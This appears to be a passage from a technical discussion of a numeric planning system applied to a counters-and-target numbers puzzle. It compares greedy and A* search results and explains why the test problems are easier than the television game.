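The planner was fast when N was small and slow otherwise, even though every action uses up a counter and four known counters never allow more than three actions. The likely cause is the estimate of the remaining distance, which looks ahead as far as N allows and ignores deletions. Without deletions, counters never become unavailable and keep their old numbers along with the new ones, so each step produces more numbers to combine. The bound guarantees that this calculation ends, despite Corrêa's undecidability result, but a high bound can make it very long.

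Soutchanski reports better results for a 2026 version, which keeps a second queue for sequences that the estimate marks as useful. The problems had at least six counters with random numbers from 0 to 100, and N was 100. The planner had 75 MB of memory and used either greedy search, which uses only the estimated remaining distance, or A*, which also counts the actions taken so far.

| Search | Addition problems solved | Time for each (seconds) | Multiplication problems solved | Time for each (seconds) |
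|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 9 of 10 | 9.1–425.4 | 10 of 10 | 9.1–15.0 |
| A* | 10 of 10 | 11.2–89.7 | 10 of 10 | 12.0–39.7 |

On the addition problems, greedy search was faster than A* in only four cases out of ten, although Soutchanski describes it as usually faster. It ran out of memory on the fifth addition problem.

These problems are easier than the television game because the targets are sums or products of the starting numbers. Six counters allow 60 × 40 × 24 × 12 × 4 = 2,764,800 sequences of five actions. If the target is the sum of all six numbers, any five additions reach it, so one sequence in 32 succeeds. A solution in the television game may need a particular mix of operations and may leave some numbers out.

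Soutchanski and Liu could not compare their planner with others because they knew of none that could solve these tasks. But the unknown counters do not make the tasks harder, since a valid plan can use only counters whose numbers are known. A closed-world planner that can compute new numbers would have the same valid plans.
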